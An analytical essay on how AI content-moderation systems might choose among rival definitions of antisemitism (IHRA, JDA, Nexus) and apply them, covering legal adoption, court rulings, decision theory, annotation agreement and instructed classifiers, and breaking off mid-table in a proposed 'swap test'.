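The argument for following governments has three premises: a system has to use some definition, elected governments have some public authority to choose one while companies have none, and governments have largely settled on the IHRA definition of antisemitism. Far more governments have adopted it than any rival text. The Combat Antisemitism Movement's *A Necessary Tool for a Challenging Moment* (2026), a report from a group that campaigns for the definition, counted 47 countries and 37 American states that had adopted it by the end of 2025. Malta was then the only EU member that had not, and the European Commission now counts all 27 members as adopters.

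These numbers are weaker evidence for the third premise than they appear, because "adopt" covers very different acts. IHRA notes that the countries on its list variously adopt, endorse, embrace, recognise or support the definition, which is not legally binding in itself. Of the 37 American states counted as adopting it, 18 acted through legislation and 19 through executive orders or proclamations, which a later governor can cancel. New York City's mayor adopted the definition by executive action in June 2025, and the next mayor revoked that action on his first day in office in January 2026.

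A law that includes a definition can have smaller effects than a non-binding resolution. On 17 November 2026 Italy's lower house gave final approval, by 147 votes to 93, to a law that includes the IHRA definition. The law has no fines or criminal penalties, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Italy adopts IHRA definition of antisemitism in new law*, but it creates a national coordinator, a three-year strategy and a database of incidents (Rahmanan, 2026, *Italy shows America how to deal with antisemitism*). The German parliament's resolution of November 2024 is non-binding, but it calls for public grants in culture and science to depend on the IHRA definition.

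Under a December 2019 executive order, US federal agencies must consider the definition when they enforce Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination in federally funded programmes, including most universities. Congress has not written this requirement into law. The Antisemitism Awareness Act, which would do so for education, passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but never became law, and a new version is pending in the Senate with 47 cosponsors. In January 2025 Harvard settled a lawsuit by agreeing to use the definition when its staff review discrimination complaints, but that month the Education Department's civil rights office settled a case with George Washington University without mentioning it.

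Some states go further. The Combat Antisemitism Movement reports that in 2025 Kansas wrote the definition into statute for education and law enforcement, Oklahoma added it to codes of conduct for public school students and staff, and Nevada applied it to discrimination in housing, employment and public accommodations. None of these measures requires an AI company's chatbot to classify a sentence in a particular way, but a customer such as a Kansas school may need a system that follows the state's definition.

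### What the courts have decided

American judges have rarely had to decide whether a speech rule based on the IHRA definition is lawful. The most direct ruling is *Students for Justice in Palestine v. Abbott* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. Student groups sued after Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's universities to revise their speech policies, set punishments for antisemitic speech that could include expulsion, and add the state's definition of antisemitism, which refers to IHRA's examples.

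Judge Robert Pitman found that the students would probably succeed in showing viewpoint discrimination, meaning that the state was penalising speech for the opinion it expressed. He relied on the two examples behind statements 3 and 4. He gave the hypothetical case of a student who calmly compares Israel's policies to those of the Nazis in class, and who could be punished for antisemitic harassment under the revised policy at the University of Texas at Austin. Pitman objected only to linking speech policies to these examples, not to policies that merely mention antisemitism. He still refused to block the policies, because the students had asked for too broad an injunction.

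A supporter of the IHRA definition could object that Pitman treated its examples as always antisemitic, when IHRA presents them as things that *could* be antisemitic, depending on context. But the Texas statute calls them "examples of antisemitism" and omits that qualification, and a student deciding whether to speak cannot know how an administrator will interpret the context.

Later rulings have left the question open. In September 2026 Pitman upheld the Austin university's cancellation of a pro-Palestinian protest and its suspension of a student, because officials had reasonably expected substantial disruption. He found no proof that the governor's order had driven the decision (Priest, 2026, *Judge rules UT did not violate rights in pro-Palestinian protest*). In July a federal judge dismissed a challenge to California's law against antisemitism in schools, partly because it was too early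 to know how the state's new civil rights office would define antisemitism (Bartov, 2026, *California law on antisemitism in schools will be enforced*).

Other cases concern discrimination. Javitch (2026) argues in *Post October 7* that American courts have recognised that anti-Zionism can be unlawful discrimination, and that a Jewish student does not lose the law's protection by identifying as a Zionist. This is compatible with Pitman's ruling, because a university can punish someone for shutting Zionist students out of a class without punishing everyone who opposes Zionism.

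The First Amendment limits governments, so a private company may remove statement 3 without violating it. The Texas case is more relevant to developers as an illustration of how an example written with a caveat can become a rule without one.

### A counting tool as a speech rule

Kenneth Stern, the lead drafter of the original text, makes the best-known argument against using the definition to regulate speech. In a September 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he describes why he began drafting it. The EUMC, the EU agency that first published the text, had been counting an attack on a Jew over Israel as antisemitic only if the attacker transferred stereotypes about Jews to Israelis. Anger at an Israeli government action did not count. In 2004 someone firebombed a Jewish school in Montreal in retaliation for Israel's assassination of a Hamas leader, which the agency's reasoning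 would not have classed as antisemitism. Stern thought that deplorable, confronted the agency's head in public, and began drafting a replacement the next month.

The examples about Israel were meant to help data collectors take what Stern calls a "societal temperature", because some ways of talking about Israel correlate with antisemitism. Such a correlation can be good enough for measuring trends but still be a bad basis for penalizing individual posts. Suppose that 60 of every 100 posts comparing Israel to Nazi Germany come from people who are hostile to Jews. If that share stays steady, a doubling of such posts is a real warning, and the other 40 distort the statistics little. But a filter that deletes all 100 also removes 40 posts by people who have no such hostility.

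Stern adds that an official definition discourages speech even when nobody is punished for it. After Columbia University adopted the IHRA definition in 2025, the historian Rashid Khalidi cancelled a course with nearly 300 students enrolled, and the genocide scholar Marianne Hirsch said she was considering leaving.

Defenders reply that nobody can fight antisemitism without defining it. Stern answers that the American Jewish Committee, founded in 1906, fought it for decades without an official definition. His answer works better for universities than for AI. An experienced person can judge each case and explain the judgement afterwards, but a classifier applies a boundary to millions of posts whether or not anyone has written it down. Outsiders can at least argue with a written definition. Kenneth Marcus of the Brandeis Center, a Jewish legal advocacy group, similarly praised Columbia's decision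 for providing "clarity, transparency and standardization".

Defenders of the IHRA definition also reply that it does not restrict speech. Paolo Emilio Russo, a member of Italy's governing coalition, said during the Italian debate that no one had ever sought to limit criticism. That claim is more plausible for a law without penalties than for the Texas policies, which suggests that the definition's effect on speech depends largely on the consequences attached to it. Defenders also don't have to treat counting as the only proper use, since IHRA itself welcomes the definition's use in content moderation.

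A developer that defers to governments should check why they adopted the definition. If a government adopted it to keep statistics comparable, that doesn't amount to a request to delete statement 3.

An AI system should also consider whether it would defer to governments' definitions of other harms. Britain banned the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation in July 2025. The High Court found the ban disproportionate in February 2026, the Court of Appeal ruled it lawful in June, and the case went on to the Supreme Court. Less democratic governments call peaceful opponents terrorists. Someone who favours official definitions can defer only to those that many independent democracies share, and the IHRA definition of antisemitism passes that test more easily than most.

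### The affected group's own understanding

Another view is that Jews should decide what counts as antisemitism. They have more experience of it than outsiders and notice coded language that others miss. They suffer most of the harm when a system fails to recognise it. And an institution that lets other minorities say what demeans them owes Jews the same treatment.

One British precedent is the 1999 Macpherson report on the police investigation into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. It recommended that police record an incident as racist if the victim or anyone else perceives it that way. The rule makes sure that officers take a complaint seriously, but a court still decides what happened.

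The European Commission defends the IHRA definition partly on these grounds. It calls its approach "victim-centred" and cites a survey of Jewish Europeans by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency as evidence that the definition's examples reflect what "the vast majority perceives as antisemitic". Cregor (2026) reports in *Italy formally adopts IHRA definition of antisemitism* that Italian Jewish groups welcomed their country's new law and rejected the claim that it would stifle criticism of Israel.

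Jewish opinion is far from unanimous, though. In a 2021 poll of American Jewish voters by the Jewish Electorate Institute, a quarter agreed that Israel is an apartheid state. In a 2025 *Washington Post* poll, about four in ten American Jews said Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Agreeing with an accusation is not quite the same as judging that it isn't antisemitic, but few people consider their own opinions antisemitic.

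*IHRA Definition of Antisemitism* (2026), by the American Jewish organisation New Jewish Narrative, argues against putting the definition into law. It points out that Israelis naturally hold their own country to a higher standard than other countries, which is close to what statement 7 does.

Palestinians also have a claim to a say in how antisemitism is defined, because restrictions on speech about Israel affect them more than most people. In November 2026 the Good Law Project, a British campaign group, threatened to sue the government for encouraging English schools and colleges to adopt the IHRA definition. The group had spoken to Palestinian parents and students. The Jerusalem Post's *British gov't faces lawsuit over schools adopting IHRA antisemitism definition* quotes it asking whether students whose relatives Israel has killed in Gaza would be unable to call Israel a racist state.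 The government's guidance need not have that effect, but a cautious teacher might think it forbids the statement.

Deferring to every affected group can also produce contradictory rules. Stern imagines a university that adopts both the IHRA definition and a Canadian group's definition of anti-Palestinian racism. He asks whether a professor who called Palestinians an "invented" people would face a complaint, and whether each side could report the other for claiming all the land "from the river to the sea". He argues that the university often could not enforce one definition without violating the other.

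A defender can answer that a group's majority view can count even if the group is not unanimous, and that affected people can have great influence without having a veto. That seems right. Jewish readers' reports about statement 3 are strong evidence of the harm it does them. They are weaker evidence of what the speaker meant, and they do not determine how much a Palestinian speaker should give up to prevent that harm.

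### Expert judgement

Some of the disputed questions have answers that most people do not know, such as whether an image of Israel as an octopus repeats a Nazi cartoon, or whether a phrase is a known code for Jews. People who have studied the subject for decades are more likely to answer them correctly, and developers already defer to doctors about medicine for the same reason. On this argument, developers should let historians and other specialists write the definition.

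Both the JDA and the IHRA definition have support from specialists, and IHRA credits its definition to the experts on its committee. A list of signatures shows how many scholars support a text but not how many would refuse to sign it, so neither side can show a consensus by counting names. Two historians can also agree about everything that happened in 1948 and disagree about whether Jews have a right to a state without either making a historical mistake.

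A developer could still rely on scholars for the history of images, codes and conspiracy myths, where they mostly agree, but not for questions where their disagreement depends on political values. It would then defer to them on statement 1, about Jews controlling the banks, but not on much of the argument over statement 3.

### Only what all the definitions share

A cautious developer could act only on cases where the definitions agree. A platform that deletes someone's post should be able to give a reason that people on every reasonable side of the dispute could accept. It can do that for statement 1, which all three definitions condemn, but not for statement 3, so it should remove statement 1 and leave statement 3 up.

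A filter that acts only on cases every definition covers leaves up all posts that only the broad definition covers. Although this approach sounds neutral, supporters of the broad definition get the same result as if the platform had rejected it. The set of agreed cases also shrinks with each definition the developer consults, so the developer should count only definitions that pass the earlier tests for ruling out manufactured controversies.

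The complaint about neutrality is harder to answer. If a platform leaves a disputed post up, a Jewish user who wanted it removed has lost in practice, even if the platform explains that it has declined to judge the case and is not declaring the post harmless. The approach works best when a platform that doesn't remove a post can do something else, such as send it to a human reviewer or let readers hide it.

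### A fair public procedure

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task is not to discover the true morality and build it into machines. People will go on disagreeing about values for good reasons, and nobody has a right simply to impose theirs on everyone else. Developers should therefore look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair. Gabriel discussed three ways to find them:

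- **Overlapping consensus.** People with different moral views may support the same principles, each for their own reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights. Both sides of the dispute over statement 3 can accept a right to free expression and a right to live without discrimination. They disagree about which should give way.
- **A veil of ignorance.** In this thought experiment, from the philosopher John Rawls, people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Someone might turn out to be a Jewish student who meets statement 3 every day, or a Palestinian student who wants to post it. They would have reason to reject a rule that ignores the reader and a rule that ignores the writer. Many would probably ask for a way to hide the post from people who do not want to see it, and for a right of appeal.
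- **Social choice.** A procedure can combine people's actual views, for instance by voting, and the result then depends heavily on the method.

A fair procedure gives the losing side a better reason to accept the result than the other answers do. But somebody has to decide who takes part before the procedure can start. Jews are about one in five hundred of the world's people, so a global vote on the definition of antisemitism would be decided almost entirely by non-Jews. A vote among "those affected" requires someone to decide who is affected, which is already part of the dispute. Even a careful process may not win acceptance, as the reception of Britain's definition of anti-Muslim hostility shows.

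Even an imperfect public process has an advantage over a private meeting of a company's policy team, because people can see who took part and can object. Organisers can reserve places for the groups with the most at stake and rule out some results beforehand, such as treating Holocaust denial as an open question.

### The choice of the deployer or user

The last option is to let customers choose the definition, so that a model's developer does not have to impose one on all of them. A Jewish school, a university debating society and a human rights organisation have different needs, and each knows its own needs better than the developer does. Google's filters already let customers choose a threshold, but not a definition.

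The argument assumes that the person who chooses the definition is the person who lives with the result, which is often false. Someone who hides statement 3 from their own feed affects mainly themselves. But a forum owner who picks the narrowest definition affects every Jewish member, and one who picks the broadest affects every member who wants to criticise Israel. A person who wants help writing abuse would choose whichever definition permits it.

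The developer can respond by preventing any setting from switching off the agreed cases and by requiring deployers to tell users which definition they have chosen. But most people never change their settings, so the default definition will decide most cases, and the developer still has to choose that default using one of the other five answers.

### Choosing before the argument ends

A platform may have to act while it is still unsure which definition to use. Suppose it has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are antisemitic on every definition, 100 only on a broad definition, and 800 on none. It can follow the broad definition and remove 200 posts, or a narrow one and remove 100. Let *p* be the platform's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the broad definition is the right one to use. Each missed case does 1 unit of harm, and each wrongful removal does *r* units. Assume for simplicity that the classifier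 applies either definition perfectly.

| | Cost if the broad definition is right | Cost if the narrow definition is right |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 200 posts (broad) | 0 | 100*r* |
| Remove 100 posts (narrow) | 100 | 0 |

The expected cost of following the broad definition is 100*r*(1 − *p*), and that of following the narrow one is 100*p*. The broad definition is better only when

*p* > *r* / (1 + *r*).

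If a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a missed case, *r* is 2, and the platform needs a credence above two thirds in the broad definition to remove posts by it. At a credence of 0.6, the expected loss is 80 under the broad definition and 60 under the narrow one. The platform should then follow the narrow definition even though it thinks the broad one is more likely to be right. The agreed posts don't affect the comparison, because both policies remove them.

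The formula does not give a value for *r*, and people will disagree about that too. Someone who thinks a missed case is just as bad as a wrongful removal sets *r* at 1 and needs a credence of only one half to remove a post, so at 0.6 they would remove all 200. An average can also hide who is harmed, since a missed case mostly harms Jewish readers and a wrongful removal harms the writer.

### Can anyone have a credence in a definition?

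It is fair to ask what a credence of 0.6 in the broad definition could mean, because no later observation will show that the definition was right. A weather forecaster who gives a 60 per cent chance of rain, by contrast, can check the forecast the next day.

The value of *p* could be a credence about the posts. Once the platform has fixed what it means by antisemitism, say hostility to Jews as Jews, a given writer usually either is or isn't hostile, even if the text doesn't show it. If the platform expects 60 of the 100 disputed posts to come from hostile writers, it can use 0.6 for *p* in the formula. Researchers can test this estimate by looking into a sample of the writers. A reviewer who can read a writer's other posts may be able to tell whether that writer is hostile, so human review is worth paying for if the mistakes it prevents would do enough harm to justify the expense.

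The credence could instead be about values. Some philosophers think there are moral facts, including facts about which concept of antisemitism people ought to use, and that a person can be uncertain about them as about anything else. The calculation makes sense on that view, but it still needs a common scale for how bad each error is. A supporter of the broad definition may think a missed case is much worse than a supporter of the narrow one does, and there may be no neutral way to convert one estimate into the other.

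If no fact settles the matter, *p* can still serve as a weight for how much each side's view should count, but it cannot measure the chance of being right. With equal weights, the broad definition is the better choice only if a wrongful removal does less harm than a missed case. Evidence cannot determine the correct weight, so it has to be justified on grounds of fairness, which leads back to Gabriel's problem. A company that calls its chosen weight a probability is presenting a political decision as a measurement.

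### Statistics, removal and advice

The formula quantifies the case for using different definitions for different purposes. If a monitoring group thinks that wrongly counting a post is only a quarter as bad as missing one, *r* is 0.25, and a credence above one fifth in the broad definition is enough to favour it. The official definition also makes figures easier to compare. The American Jewish Committee (AJC) lists Britain's Community Security Trust and Austria's Forum Against Antisemitism among the groups that use it to record data. A group can avoid choosing a definition by reporting two figures for the 1,000 posts: the 100 that every definition covers and the 100 that only the broad one covers.

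Automatic removal offers no such option, because a post either stays up or is deleted. Where *r* is 2 or more, there is a good argument for automatically deleting only the agreed cases and sending the rest to people who can look at the context. A platform for Jewish teenagers might put *r* much lower than a platform for political debate would, and it could defend a broader rule if it told users about it.

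Advice is different because an answer can include more than one verdict. If a user asks about statement 3, a chatbot can explain how IHRA and the JDA each classify it. Sometimes the user's situation determines which definition matters. A Kansas school official who asks how to handle a complaint about statement 3 needs to know what the state's statute requires, whatever the developer thinks of the IHRA definition.

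## Applying a written definition: annotators and instructed classifiers

After a developer chooses the IHRA definition of antisemitism for its filter, human annotators and models have to apply it to thousands of posts. Because the definition is short, it leaves many posts undecided, and both annotators and models fill the gaps with whatever concept of antisemitism they had already learned.

### One stated rule or each person's own view

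Before hiring annotators, a developer has to decide what to ask them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, the developer writes one rule and everyone applies it, including annotators who think it is wrong. In descriptive annotation, each annotator gives a personal view, so the labels show the range of opinion among annotators about each post.

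Prescriptive annotation suits a company with a policy to enforce. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to about 300 pages when a whistleblower leaked them in 2021, and a model doing the moderators' job needs training labels that follow those guidelines. Descriptive annotation suits a researcher who wants to know whether Jewish and Palestinian readers interpret statement 3, "The State of Israel is a racist endeavour", differently. Requiring all the readers to follow a rulebook would remove that difference from the data.

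The choice also determines how to interpret a disagreement over a label. Under a prescriptive scheme, either someone misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, and the developer can fix both. Under a descriptive scheme, the disagreement may reflect a real difference of opinion or may be carelessness, and telling the two apart takes statistical work. Descriptive labels that represent a population are also expensive to collect. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected ratings from 641 people for only 15 posts.

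They criticize datasets whose builders give annotators a brief definition, leave the rest to personal judgement, and then treat the resulting labels as correct. Such labels neither show what any group of people thinks nor consistently follow a stated policy.

### How kappa works

Developers usually check whether annotators apply a rule consistently by calculating kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts. Both call 10 of them antisemitic, both call 80 not antisemitic, and each flags 5 that the other does not. They agree on 90 per cent of the posts.

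That sounds better than it is, because most of the posts are harmless and two people could agree on many of them without reading. Each annotator said "antisemitic" 15 times in 100. If they had handed out labels at random at that rate, they would have agreed on a share of

0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745.

Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

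A Cohen's kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between two annotators, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to larger groups.

Kappa depends heavily on how common the category is. If the annotators still split on 10 posts but both flag 45, kappa rises to 0.80. If both flag only 2, it falls to 0.23. They agree on 90 posts in all three cases, so comparing kappas from two datasets is not very informative unless antisemitic posts are about equally common in both.

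Röttger and colleagues tested how much a written rule improves agreement among annotators, as measured by Fleiss' kappa. They divided 60 annotators into three groups and asked each group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal view | 74% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
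| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. Annotators who had it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own view, which suggests that they were giving their own view too. IHRA's core sentence about "a certain perception of Jews" is similarly short, so an annotator who has only that sentence will probably fall back on personal judgement. The experiment shows that detail makes annotators consistent, but not that their labels are correct, since they can all apply a bad rule in the same way.

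### Turning IHRA into labelling rules

Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling (2019), in *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content*, wrote annotation guidelines for the IHRA definition of antisemitism. They numbered its parts so that annotators could refer to them, and added an annex of "inferences" explaining what they took the text to imply. The definition mentions classic stereotypes but doesn't list most of them, so the annex provides long lists, including hooked noses and control of Hollywood.

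They also told annotators to judge what readers would take from a message and ignore the sender's intent. Their example is a Twitter bot that posts random lines of Shakespeare, one of which was "Hebrew, a Jew, and not worth the name of a Christian". Nobody meant anything by posting it, but the line might still spread contempt for Jews. This rule spares annotators from guessing at motives. It also departs from definitions that depend on motive, such as the Nexus Document's.

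Some of the inferences settle disputed cases. The authors read IHRA's example about calling Israel a racist endeavour as covering the claim that the state is racist as such, or that it is an apartheid state, but not as making every accusation of racism antisemitic. They treat an accusation of genocide against the Palestinians as a Nazi comparison. A critic can object that IHRA's text mentions neither apartheid nor accusations of genocide against Israel, and that the JDA says comparisons with apartheid are not antisemitic in themselves. The authors can answer that a usable guide has to decide these cases, and that they published their decisions for anyone to challenge. That is a good defence of publishing the annex, but it doesn't show that IHRA implies everything in it.

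In their trial, two annotators went through 172 tweets containing "Jew" or a word beginning with it. One marked 31 as antisemitic or probably antisemitic and the other marked 21. For 247 tweets containing "Israel", another pair marked 31 and 23. The authors attributed most of the differences to missing context and lapses of attention. One annotator, for instance, did not recognise a group that monitors antisemitism and flagged its tweet. Disagreements over the definition itself were relatively rare, but earlier trial rounds had already revealed many of them, and the authors had addressed those in the annex.

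*Antisemitic Messages?* (Jikeli, Karali and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 6,941 tweets that the project produced later. Eight trained annotators worked in changing pairs. To keep them to the IHRA definition, the project required anyone who marked a tweet as antisemitic to pick the section of the definition that it matched. Annotators could also tick a box if they disagreed with the result, whether the definition classed the tweet as antisemitic or not, so they could record their own opinion without changing the label. A count of those ticks would be worth publishing with any dataset of this kind, because it would show how often annotators disagreed with the definition.

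The pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.66 before discussion. They then talked through every disagreement, settled almost all of them and dropped the rest. This raised kappa to nearly 1, which the authors rightly call artificial because kappa assumes that people label independently. The authors also doubt that kappa is an appropriate measure for their dataset at all. Developers should still look at the earlier figure, because a classifier gets the written rules but not the discussion.

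Other teams have written different rulebooks from the same IHRA definition. For *Subverting the Jewtocracy* (2021), three annotators labelled each post and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 before discussing their differences. *Antisemitic comments on Facebook pages of leading British, French, and German media* expanded the definition into 57 stereotypes and themes. Datasets labelled according to IHRA can therefore follow different rules, and a developer who combines them may be mixing policies without knowing it.

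### Twenty-six categories

Wiedemann and Wehrend's codebook divides antisemitism into 26 categories. A master's student in antisemitism research used it to label 803 German posts, and a second student, from computational linguistics, labelled a random half of them. The two students agreed about 86 per cent of the time on whether a post was antisemitic, with a kappa of about 0.72. On the individual categories, kappa was above 0.4 for only 16 of the 26.

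Wiedemann and Wehrend's kappa of 0.72 is not clearly better than the 0.66 of Jikeli's team, because the two studies sampled differently. Wiedemann and Wehrend deliberately sampled for antisemitic posts, and their figures imply a chance agreement of about 51 per cent, close to the most favourable case for kappa. In most of the American samples, less than a fifth of the tweets were antisemitic.

The results for single categories are more useful. The table shows the students' agreement alongside the performance of gpt-oss 120b, which the researchers used to label their full collection. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the relevant posts and wrongly flags few others.

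| Category | Posts | Kappa between the students | F1 of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi analogy | 21 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Racist state | 17 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Genocide accusation | 61 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Apartheid analogy | 23 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Boycott calls | 17 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Jews or Israel as evil | 31 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Israel solely to blame for the conflict | 17 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Double standards | 3 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

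Several of these categories have very few posts, so the figures are rough. Even so, the students agreed most about some of the features that are most disputed between the rival definitions. A comparison with the Nazis is usually explicit, while deciding whether a post portrays Israel as evil by nature takes interpretation. Two people can almost always agree on whether a post contains a Nazi comparison and still disagree about whether that makes it antisemitic.

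The codebook settles that second question in advance. When the researchers reduced a model's answers to yes or no, they counted a post as antisemitic if it fell into any of the 26 categories, including boycott calls, which IHRA's text does not mention. Accusations of genocide became the largest category on Facebook after the attack of 7 October 2023. Wiedemann and Wehrend acknowledge that more and more observers now believe Israel's conduct in Gaza met the criteria for genocide, but argue that this was probably not yet true in the months they studied. A reader who disagrees will also dispute part of the increase in antisemitism they measured.

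### The missing comparison

Wiedemann and Wehrend think the JDA would have been harder to use, because a post's text rarely reveals context or intent. Ullrich considers it an effective tool for classification because it separates what is antisemitic in itself from what is not. He has a point about boycotts and opposition to Zionism, where annotators can find an answer in the JDA but not in the IHRA definition. Researchers could easily test the dispute by having two groups label the same posts, one with a JDA rulebook and the other with an equally detailed IHRA rulebook, and comparing the groups' kappas and labels.

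No published study seems to have done this. The verdicts would be particularly useful because they would show how many real posts are disputed cases. Jikeli's team collected similar data when it made annotators choose a section of the IHRA definition. With those choices, researchers could count the tweets that qualify as antisemitic only because of the examples on self-determination, double standards and Nazi comparisons, but the 2023 release included only the yes-or-no label.

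Halevy and colleagues left out campus incidents with only anti-Israel labels. They judged for themselves which categories both definitions cover, and nobody labelled the incidents twice. Some of the categories they kept are more controversial than they hoped. "Suppression", which applies to 28 per cent of the incidents, includes attempts to shut down speakers at pro-Israel events. A person following the JDA could consider shouting down an Israeli minister illiberal but not antisemitic. Other categories include mistreatment of students for their "perceived association with Israel", which may or may not be hostility to them as Jews.

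### Label the features first

A single round of labelling can produce verdicts under several definitions if annotators record only what a post contains and the developer then applies each definition's rules to those records. Chalmers's advice to replace a disputed word with several clearer ones leads to much the same practice.

The next table does this for the eight statements. Three rules produce the verdicts:

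1. If the writer only reports someone else's words, the verdict is "no".
2. If the writer applies a stereotype to Jews, or blames a Jewish institution for what Israel does, the verdict is "yes".
3. In all other cases, look up the feature in the definition.

"Context" means the definition lists the feature as possibly antisemitic or makes the answer depend on the speaker's reasons. "No" means the feature is not antisemitic in itself under the definition, and "no rule" means the definition doesn't address it.

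| Statement | What an annotator records | IHRA | JDA | Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jews control the banks | Target: Jews. Claim of collective power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The synagogue is to blame | Target: Jewish institution. Blame for Israel's acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Israel is a racist endeavour | Target: Israel. Calls the state itself racist | Context | No rule | No |
| 4. Israel acts like the Nazis | Target: Israel. Nazi comparison | Context | No rule | No rule |
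| 5. Boycott Israel | Target: Israel. Boycott tied to policies | No rule | No | No |
| 6. I oppose Zionism | Target: Zionism. Opposed as nationalism | No rule | No | No |
| 7. Israel's army must never kill a civilian | Target: Israel. Stated double standard | Context | No | Context |
| 8. Newspaper prints a slur | Slur against Jews. Reported, not endorsed | No | No | No |

Listing the rules this way shows choices that a yes-or-no label hides. IHRA says only that its examples *could* be antisemitic. Strictly, that applies to statements 1 and 2 as well, so their "yes" comes from the second rule, not from IHRA. Few people would object to the second rule, but the developer should write it down. The developer also has to decide what to do about "no rule", which depends on what the labels are for.

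A definition labelled "narrow" can give a firmer result than one labelled "broad". If the writer of statement 3 adds that Jews in Israel must not live there as equals, the result under the JDA, the supposedly narrower definition, changes to "yes", because guideline 10 treats that denial as antisemitic on its face. The result under IHRA is still "context".

If annotators record each tweet's features, the definition can change without new labels, provided that the new one uses only features already recorded. Annotators in the 2019 trial took about two minutes per tweet. At that pace, two people labelling each of 6,941 tweets would need about 460 hours between them, and another 460 for every further definition. Recording features would take longer the first time, but a new definition would then require rewriting only the rules.

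That condition is a limitation because somebody has to choose the features. A list that includes "calls the state racist" but leaves out "offers evidence" suits IHRA better than the JDA, which protects evidence-based criticism. Some features are also hard to observe. The double standard is explicit in statement 7, but real writers rarely state theirs, so an annotator would have to know what they say about other countries. The Nexus Document's test of whether someone treats Israel differently *solely* because it is a Jewish state is even harder to apply. In such cases, the annotator should record "cannot tell" and wait for more information before reaching a verdict.

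### Classifiers that read the definition

An instructed classifier is a model that receives a written definition or policy with each request and labels content by it. Developers can change the policy by editing the text. An older kind of classifier learns one policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means collecting new examples and retraining the model.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models built to take any written policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with reasoning. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The company Zentropi has since described a much smaller model, CoPE, which it trained on content paired with policies that contradict each other, so that the model could not succeed by memorising one of them. General-purpose models can also apply a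 written policy, and most of the evidence on antisemitism concerns general-purpose models.

Patel and colleagues tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets from a later version of the dataset that Jikeli's team built. They gave the models more help in stages:

- **No definition.** The model simply judged whether the tweet was antisemitic.
- **IHRA's core definition.** Most models did about as well as before or slightly worse. One, QwQ 32B, gained 0.03 in F1.
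- **The definition with its eleven examples.** Most models improved, but Llama 8B and Mistral 24B got worse.
- **A sequence of five reasoning steps.** All the models improved on their earlier scores.

Llama 8B and Mistral 24B were two of the three models that had not cited IHRA when asked to define antisemitism. Patel and colleagues suggest that these two models may have seen less of the IHRA definition in training. This explanation is only a guess, because the third model, a DeepSeek model, did not get worse with the examples.

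In the five steps, the model had to break the post into parts, look for sarcasm and quotation, decide whether the author was promoting antisemitism or exposing it, check the post against IHRA, and judge the author's stance towards Jews. The researchers then removed one step at a time. The models did worse without the step about exposing antisemitism, but most of them may have done slightly better without the step about IHRA. Perhaps a model instructed to compare a post with eleven examples finds a match too readily, though the difference may also be noise.

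The best model, Llama 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66 on the whole dataset when the researchers took a majority vote over 30 runs. Part of the shortfall arose because the models saw only the text, while the annotators could also look at images, links and replies. Newer models probably do better. Wiedemann and Wehrend's best result was 0.83. However, their dataset had a higher share of antisemitic posts, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, and they had adjusted their prompt to correct errors they noticed while labelling.

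Halevy and colleagues found that the most useful kind of instruction depends on the kind of incident. For incidents that consist mainly of words, such as conspiracy myths, adding definitions raised GPT-4o's F1 from 56 to 67 per cent. For physical acts such as vandalism, definitions did not help, but labelled examples raised F1 from 56 to 66 per cent. This makes sense because physical damage is easy to recognise without a definition, whereas recognising a reworded myth requires an explanation of the myth.

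Giving a model definitions can also increase its false alarms. The researchers invented reports of harmless events, such as a Passover seder, to test whether models would flag any mention of Jewish life as antisemitic. Llama 3B flagged 2 per cent of them without definitions and 13 per cent with them. GPT-4o flagged none, but did poorly on articles from real student newspapers. Annotators judged that 19 of 224 articles described an antisemitic incident. GPT-4o found 10 of those and wrongly flagged 27 others.

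Their prompt also shows how easily a disputed definition can end up in a prompt meant to avoid it. They opened with a minimal definition, "hostility to, prejudice towards, or discrimination against Jews", to avoid prejudging questions about Israel. Later, the prompt defined "antisemitic expression" by reference to the US State Department's definition, and the State Department uses IHRA's. Developers who want a model to follow one definition should check the whole prompt for references to others.

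### The swap test

Patel and colleagues tested only the IHRA definition, on tweets that people had labelled under it. A model can score well on such a test by following the definition in the prompt or, if its default definition already resembles IHRA's, by ignoring the prompt. The finding that the core definition made little difference fits either explanation.

A developer can test whether a model applies the written definition or its own idea of antisemitism by swapping the definition. The test needs a set of agreed posts, which annotators label the same way under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition and the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism (JDA), and a set of disputed posts, which annotators label antisemitic under IHRA but not under JDA. The model labels every post three times, once under each definition and once with no definition. If it applies the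 definition it is given, its labels should change between IHRA and JDA on the disputed posts and stay the same on the agreed ones.

Suppose a model gives these answers on 100 disputed posts:

| Definition supplied | Posts it calls antisemitic | Correct under that definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | Not applicable |
| IHRA rulebook | 90 | 90 |
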